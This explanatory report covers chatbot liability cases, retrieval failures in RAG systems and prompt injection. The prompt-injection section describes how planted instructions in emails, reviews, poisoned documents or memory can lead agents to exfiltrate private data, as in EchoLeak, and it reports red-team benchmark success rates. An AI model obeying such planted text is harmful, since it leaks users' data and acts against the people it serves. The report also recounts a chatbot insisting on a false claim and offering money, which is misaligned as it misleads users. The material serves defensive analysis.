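Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything there, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was responsible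 for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade news article, reports that the airline said this, but the airline only implied it.

Once the statement was attributed to Air Canada, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it was negligent in making the statement, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, and found that Moffatt's quick application for a refund was consistent with this. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

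*Moffatt* is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The airline, represented by an employee, did not submit the contract terms it relied on, any evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, or any information about how the chatbot worked. The customer used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

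The customer lost a later Chinese case that looks similar. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for a sibling's application, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports in *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*.

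The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone explains that the court also treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused him actual harm. Thorpe, writing for an academic jobs site, reports that the court found Liang had neither relied on the output nor suffered tangible harm, because he had checked the facts himself.

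Moffatt had spent money before learning the truth, whereas Liang found the official admissions documents before spending any. Air Canada's chatbot was also wrong about the airline's own refund policy, which the airline knew and could have checked the chatbot against. The chatbot Liang used was wrong about another organization's campus, one of countless facts that a user might ask about. Even in Moffatt's case, the tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract. It awarded compensation for a careless statement, which came to much the same amount.

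### Defamation

A defamatory statement harms the reputation of someone other than the reader, and it may do no harm if the reader doesn't believe it.

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a US radio host known for defending gun rights, of embezzling money from the group. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found the claim was false within about an hour and a half and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

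A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, and Goldman quotes its reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Under state law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, had read its warnings about errors, and knew that the lawsuit he was asking about was too recent for the version he was using to have information on it. The court held that a reasonable person in his position would not have believed the answer without checking it.

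The court also found no fault, and Walters received nothing. He had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he failed to do so. He also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

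Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to show much about stronger ones. He also reasonably worries that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard a court would use to judge whether it was negligent, while a smaller developer might fail the same test.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to people who it says believed the false statement and acted on it. Its staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued the company. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), these economic losses make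 the case considerably stronger.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and claimed in a letter that its damages exceeded $24 million. So far the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had acted too late and returned it to state court. Google could already have known from the $24 million letter that the case qualified for federal court, as Mealey's reported in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed Wolf River, so the $24 million is a claim and not a measured loss.

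Two other claimants have got past the first stage of their suits against Google, though neither has proved his case. In July 2026 Google failed to end a Delaware suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a claim by James Keene proceed. Keene, an author who says he once worked for the FBI, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He also alleges that false statements kept appearing long after he complained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

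Google lost a case in Germany, where a Munich regional court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 to a publishing house that an AI Overview had linked to subscription scams. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court held Google directly liable. PPC Land reports in *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* that the court did so because the summary combined several sources into a new answer, with claims and a structure that no single source contained. A search in February, after the publisher had sent Google a formal warning, still returned a similar answer.

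The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs, Connor of Deutsche Welle reports. It awarded no damages. The order is provisional, and Google said it would appeal. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* also mentions a German case that a surgeon lost, so the Munich decision is not settled German law.

### Do companies pay for what their chatbots write?

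The PYMNTS headline "You Own What Your Chatbot Says" is wrong as a general rule about who pays. It is roughly right for Air Canada and for Google in Munich, where neither company could avoid responsibility for the text.

| Case | Who believed the statement? | Was the company at fault? | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The customer, reasonably | Yes, it took too little care | Full-price fares | C$812.02 |
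| Liang, Hangzhou | Nobody, after a check | Not proved | None proved | Nothing |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Nobody | Not proved | None, as Walters admitted | Nothing |
| Publisher v. Google, Munich | No proof needed | No proof needed for an injunction | No proof needed for an injunction | Ban on repeating the claims; 80% of costs |

The Munich publisher had less to prove because it asked the court for an injunction to stop the statements. German law generally requires fault and a loss for damages, but not for an injunction. A company that loses an injunction case still has to pay lawyers and suppress the false output, but it doesn't owe the claimant for lost business unless the claimant proves both.

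The courts disagreed most about warnings. The Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour, while the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. They differed partly because the readers were different. Walters's case concerned one experienced user who had already seen the model invent things. An AI Overview reaches anyone who searches, and the Munich judges found nothing in it to suggest that the content might be unreliable. A warning therefore seems to help most when the company can show that a particular reader took it seriously. Goldman points out that if a general notice were always enough, there would be little point in suing over hallucinations.

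*Moffatt* is the closest precedent for a deployer such as the furniture shop. The assistant's 60-day answer was about the shop's own policy, and the customer who kept her chair too long had no reason to doubt it. If she had read the returns page on day 20 and sent the chair back in time, she would, like Liang, have received a false answer but suffered no loss. A notice under the chat window might help the shop, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle that, because the tribunal did not discuss any warning on Air Canada's chatbot.

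A complaint to the company could matter more in a defamation case than a notice warning users about errors. OpenAI had no way of knowing about the false claim against Walters before Riehl read it, and Walters never requested a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages. Keene says that he told Google about the false statements and that they continued for more than a year after they first appeared. If he can prove that, Google will have a harder time arguing that it did not know.

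## Retrieval errors

When Air Canada's chatbot misstated the refund rule, its answer also contained a link to the page with the correct rule. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should prevent such mismatches, because the model is given the relevant page when it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call this an "open-book" setting, unlike a "closed-book" one, where the model relies on what it learned in training. RAG reduces errors, but the software can still fetch the wrong page or the model can misread the page it is given.

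### From help page to answer

Before the furniture shop's assistant can search the help pages, the software splits each page into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A whole page may cover a dozen subjects and would fill much of the context window. A bad split can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "you can return furniture within 30 days" and the next begins with "except made-to-order sofas", a search may find the first without the second.

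Next, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program also turns the customer's question into a vector, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors point in the direction closest to the question's. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems combine this with a keyword search.

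Similarity doesn't show whether a passage is true or current. Suppose the shop allowed 60 days until last year and nobody deleted the old page. The two returns pages differ by one number, so their vectors are nearly identical and either could rank first. This could produce the assistant's 60-day answer even if the model copied its source exactly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list freshness checks among the defences for this stage.

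If the collection lacks the right page, the search still returns the closest passages it has. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The researchers suspect the search picked this case because its text mentions "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was named William Luther.

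A collection can also contain a document that should not be there. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions to his sanctions order as an exhibit. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis added the opinion's full text and turned its citations into links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both replaced the text with an image within a few days. The databases included the opinion by accident, but an attacker can plant a document on purpose. A search without access controls can also return a file that the user has no right to see.

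Many systems then use a slower program to rerank the best candidates, and put the top few into the context window. If the shop's software takes five passages and the right one ranks sixth, the model doesn't receive it. Fifty passages would probably include it, but Magesh and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that passages that only look relevant can make answers worse.

A model can still give a wrong answer when the search retrieves the right passage. It may apply a general rule it saw often in training instead of the special rule in the passage. It may also have to choose between conflicting passages. In law, that choice depends on which court ruled and when. Lexis+ AI's search once found the right case, *People v. Lopez*, but the model misread it and described a rule from *Arturo D.* as valid while citing *Lopez*, the decision that overturned that rule.

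The last step is citation. Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support it, even if the answer is correct. They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They think the tool may add citations after writing the answer and leave out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the claims that most need checking would have no links to their sources.

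### When the search misses

For a question that one passage can answer, these steps reduce to a product:

P(supported answer) = P(right passage retrieved) × P(passage used correctly, once retrieved)

If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 95% of the time, 85.5% of answers are correct and supported (0.90 × 0.95). The search misses the passage for 10% of questions, and the model misuses it for another 4.5%. A better model cannot raise the share of correct, supported answers above 90% unless the search improves too. The share is lower for questions that need several passages. If a question needs three, and the search finds each independently 90% of the time, the share is 0.90³ × 0.95, or about 69%.

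It matters a great deal whether the model guesses or abstains after a retrieval miss. Suppose a guess is right one time in five and a misused passage always produces a wrong answer. The last column uses the shop's figures from earlier, where a correct automatic reply saves £5 and a wrong one costs £15.

| After a missed passage, the model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net saving per 100 questions |
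|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | £250 |
| abstains | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% | £360 |

Guessing gives slightly higher accuracy but nearly three times as many wrong answers, and it saves the shop less money. The two extra points of correct answers come from lucky guesses that no passage supports.

A failed search is hard to notice because the search always returns something. To catch the failure, a developer has to set a minimum similarity score or have a program check whether the passages contain an answer. Either check can reject a useful passage, and neither would stop the shop's old returns page, which is highly similar to the question and answers it clearly.

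### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Legal publishers were early sellers of RAG tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose questions to make the tools look bad.

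Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen their grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the researchers on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate, with valid citations | Incomplete | False or misgrounded | False or misgrounded, excluding incomplete answers |
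|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same error rate across all questions, but full answers from Ask Practical Law AI were about twice as likely to contain an error as those from Lexis+ AI.

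One objection to the study is that it at first covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides instead of case law and is therefore a poor basis for judging Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's fuller tool. It gave access after the first results came out, and that tool produced false or misgrounded answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

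The vendors could also object to the definition of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or misgrounded, whereas LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents. The rates would be much lower under the narrower definition. But the broader one is closer to what a lawyer needs. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. U.S.*, a real Supreme Court case, for the opposite of what the court decided, and a brief that repeated this would be wrong even though the case exists.

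Criticism of the mix of questions is fairer, because the researchers designed many of them to probe weaknesses and nobody knows how often lawyers ask similar ones. But the trick questions didn't cause the result, since accuracy was highest on questions with false premises and lower on the kinds lawyers usually ask. Westlaw's score also suffered because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

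These figures are out of date. A journal published the study in 2025, which makes the data look newer than it is. UNC Law Library quoted the range of 17% to 33% in the present tense in June 2026, when the tests were two years old. Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4 during the tests, and LexisNexis released a second version of its own tool before the researchers finished revising their paper.

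### News and voting

Newer tests of assistants that search the web have found the same kinds of error. In 2025 journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of such broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC and describes its design in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

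According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, a category broader than hallucination. The most common problem was missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the later one. The graders worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, so they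 had a reason to be strict about attribution, but they were also well placed to spot a misquoted story.

Voting rules are a harder test of retrieval because they differ by state and change between elections, and old pages often stay online. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models with web search in June 2026. The researchers asked 15 practical questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources.

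In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct on the main point but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, 55% of answers across all models were accurate and complete, a drop mostly due to more omissions.

An outdated source can lead a model to give voters the wrong deadline. In Arizona, if officials could not match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter used to have five business days after a federal election to fix the problem, but for 2026 the limit was five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the fifth calendar day was Sunday the 8th and the fifth business day was Tuesday the 10th. A voter who trusted the answer could have been two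 days late.

The differences between states give some idea of whether retrieval or the model itself failed. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of answers fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that all the models had difficulty finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, the models ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available and some models handled it much better than others.

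The answers also depended on how a question was worded. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, as a voter unaware of the rule would have to, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and just 4 of those explained the signature check.

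The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the rates are probably worse than a national average. They asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that consumer apps have.

Other tests of election questions produced very different numbers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026. The second result is partly an artefact, because Google had begun to replace its written answers to election questions with lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions were such lists. ChatGPT's written answers also had no factual errors, but 89% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. It relied heavily on Wikipedia for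 these lists instead of the states' filing records.

At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error in a test by the company Forum AI. That test covered news and politics as well as procedure. The error rates that 2026 sources give for chatbots on elections therefore range from 0% to nearly 36%.

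### A search that may not have happened

In August 2026 lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted that their court filings contained cases invented by AI. A homeowner in Carson, California was suing State Farm and others over repairs to her house after a fire. Her lawyers found cases, quotations and holdings in State Farm's motions that did not exist. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that one of the defence lawyers, Jacquelene Robinson, then confirmed seven non-existent citations across eight filings. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

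Robinson had used Irys, a tool made for lawyers, rather than a general chatbot. She explained that she thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally, but she was wrong. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, current Irys documentation describes a separate function for checking citations and a case search that uses CourtListener, a different database from Westlaw. The documentation doesn't establish which features Robinson had at the time or which she used.

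It is therefore unclear whether this was a retrieval error. If the tool wrote the motions without searching, the seven cases were ordinary hallucinations, but if it searched and found nothing suitable, it should have abstained. Robinson apparently could not tell from the text which had happened, and the lead lawyer, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he had not known she was using AI. Looking up each citation would have exposed the seven invented cases in either case.

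### Why a citation can make things worse

A misgrounded citation passes that check because the case is real. To catch the error, a lawyer has to read the case, find out whether a later court overruled it, and compare it with the sentence it supposedly supports. Magesh and colleagues argue that this makes such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the standard that courts apply to abortion laws. It cited a real decision that no court had overturned and that had a positive symbol in the citation list. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A hurried lawyer who saw the symbol would have trusted the wrong answer more.

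A citation is evidence that an answer is correct only if correct answers get citations more often than wrong ones do. If a system attaches links to every answer, the links don't indicate which answers are correct, though they make all of them look researched. In the voting test, GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sources, while Gemini gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sources. Both were among the most accurate models, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number or type of sources. However, only about a third of the answers with no citations were accurate and complete, probably because the model had not searched.

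Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with the Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Google says the study has "serious holes".

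Most of these unsupported answers were still true. The newer model may have learned more in training and relied less on the pages it found. But a reader who finds no support at the link can't tell whether the answer is false or just poorly cited.

The furniture shop could make answers easier to check by printing the relevant sentence from its returns page, with the page's date, under each one. A customer who is told she has 60 days will probably notice if the quotation says "within 30 days". But if the software fetched the old page, the quotation will match the answer, and only the date might make her suspicious.

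## Prompt injection

An outdated returns page misleads the model by accident, but an attacker can also write a web page, email or product review containing instructions for the model to follow. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant reads customer reviews to answer a question about a chair, and one review contains an instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger. If the model treats the instruction as genuine and calls its email tool, the attack succeeds without the attacker ever opening the chat window.

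### Why the model obeys

A model receives its operator's instructions, such as a shop's rules, and outside text, such as a stranger's review, as one sequence of tokens. The labels that mark their sources are part of that sequence. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge how important an instruction is from its source. Providers train models to respect the labels, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

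Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which fix the command first and supply the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. A model that summarises reviews for a shop has to interpret each review, and it interprets the shop's rules in the same way.

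Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it less useful. For example, a user may want an assistant to work through a list of tasks in a colleague's email.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might claim to be the shop's manager and tell the assistant to approve a refund above the £500 limit. The shop is the likely victim, unless its refund software enforces the limit. Models have become much better at resisting such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time in the company's tests of users who try to override higher-ranking instructions.

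In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in something the model reads, and the user may be the victim. The attacker doesn't need to choose a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one.

Jailbreaking means coaxing a model past its provider's content rules, for example to get instructions for making a weapon. Willison treats it as a separate problem from prompt injection, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say it can be a type or a goal of prompt injection. The distinction matters to deployers because a malicious email can expose a shop's customer data without breaking any content rule. Willison notes that developers who confuse the two often dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the provider that doesn't affect them.

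### Three conditions for data theft

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the content, and the model follows them, looking up private data and sending it out with the agent's own tools.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of data theft. An agent without access to private data has none to steal, and an attacker can't plant instructions if the agent reads only text written by the deployer. If the agent can't send anything out, the model may still obey a planted instruction and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

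It is hard to block every route by which data can leave. Willison warns that any tool that can make a web request may be enough to leak data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. He cites a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private code, and publish changes where strangers could see them.

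The shop's assistant meets all three conditions if it can look up orders, read reviews and send email. The shop could send questions about reviews to a second assistant that can't access orders. It could also program its email software to send messages only to the address on the customer's order, but it would still have to block outside links and images in the replies.

These measures stop an attacker from stealing data, but not leaks that need no attacker, such as a search that fetches the wrong customer's file. They also don't stop a planted instruction from making an agent delete files or issue refunds, since neither action requires sending data anywhere.

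### EchoLeak

By June 2025 Willison had collected examples of this kind of data theft in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the stolen data was sent out.

One of the best-known cases is EchoLeak, listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker only had to send one email containing instructions for the model, and the recipient did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could fetch the email, and the model could follow the instructions. Internal information available to Copilot could then be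 sent to the attacker's server. Because the attacker never logs in, whether this counts as unauthorised access under a cyber insurance policy depends on the policy's wording.

The security group Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and said that it had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that businesses were already using the product. EchoLeak is evidence that data theft was possible for months and that a single email could get past several defences, including a filter built to catch such emails.

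### Poisoned documents

The email in EchoLeak was a poisoned document, one that an attacker places in a collection so that a search will retrieve it. Mailboxes are easy to poison because anyone who knows the address can send mail to them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who poisons a public web page and waits for an application to retrieve it.

A poisoned document can state a false refund rule, which the model then repeats. A filter that looks for instructions will miss it because the document contains none. The better defence is to control who can add documents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend listing approved sources and labelling each passage with its origin. This works well for the shop's help pages, which only employees edit, but badly for reviews, which are useful only because strangers write them.

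Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. A planted instruction that gets into those notes can affect later conversations, even after someone deletes the original document.

### Vulnerabilities and victims

There is much less public evidence of people harmed by prompt injection than of products vulnerable to it. In December 2025 OpenAI warned of attacks on its browser agent, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors AI incidents, assessed the news reports. Its *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classed the matter as a hazard, something that could plausibly lead to harm, because nobody had reported any specific harm. Prompt injection likewise hardly appears in OWASP's incident data, despite its top ranking.

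The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack can go unnoticed. The security company Gray Swan held a public competition to test whether attackers could hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. These attacks were staged and harmed nobody, but a company whose assistant was hijacked into forwarding a file might never trace the leak to the email that caused it.

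### Success rates in September 2026

Gray Swan worked with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes to turn attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The benchmark tests whether planted text can make an agent do something harmful, such as steal data, delete it or make a payment. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models.

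The table combines those results with three of Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. The filters in the last three rows are programs that look for planted instructions in what the model reads. In the browser test, a second program also checked the model's actions.

| Model | Test | Tries per scenario | Attacker succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% |
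| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| Fable 5.1 with filters | Browser, attacks reused from an older model | 10 | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 with filters | Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 with filters | Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 36 of 40 scenarios |

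The same model therefore looks almost perfectly safe or almost always breakable, depending on the test.

The benchmark results aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks, slightly more than Anthropic does. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on but tested the Claude model Fable 5.1 without the filters for planted instructions, which if anything should have put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage.

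Scores also change with the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed some of the test conditions.

The Decoder based its headline on a browser test in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. This good result doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In September, the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 of its scenarios, even with filters on.

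None of the 1,100 tries in Fable 5.1's browser test succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the tries were independent and the true rate were 0.27%, all 1,100 would still fail about one time in 20. The attacks were also first developed against the older Opus 4.7, so the test can't establish how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks designed for it.

The coding tests may instead overstate the risk, because Gray Swan trained the automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic objects that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is reasonable for an assistant that one company built for its own staff, but weaker for a widely sold coding tool, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

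In OpenAI's internal test, Astra's failure rate against indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also trained Astra with GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in that test, so Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably a better guide to attacks from other sources.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

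1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. The table compares it with two measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

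| Test | Success rate per try | Tries | At least one success, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1 with filters, first coding attacker | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40) |

The measured figures are lower because the successful attacks are concentrated in certain scenarios. In the coding test, all 200 attempts failed in 22 scenarios, while an average of about nine succeeded in each of the other 18. Further attempts add little risk where an attack never works or where one success has already caused the harm.

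Whether successful attacks are spread evenly or concentrated in a few systems makes a large difference to anyone estimating losses across many companies. Suppose 100 shops each face 100 attempts, and 1% of all attempts would succeed. If every shop is equally vulnerable, about 63 suffer at least one successful attack. If ten shops have a weakness that works 10% of the time and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, but only ten shops suffer a successful attack. Readers can't tell these situations apart from a published success rate unless it comes with a count of the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

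The formula's estimate is too low when the attacker learns from failures. Gray Swan trained its second coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 without filters rose from 9% to 57%.

An attack's outcomes for different victims are also not independent. If an attacker sends a thousand companies an email that has a 1% chance of working, the expected number of successes is ten. But those successes may not be spread out. If all the companies use the same assistant with the same settings, there might be a 1% chance that the email works on every company, and otherwise it fails on all of them.

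### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find attacks on this agent before outsiders do.

OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before finalizing an attack, this attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and test the draft several times. OpenAI expects it to have an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

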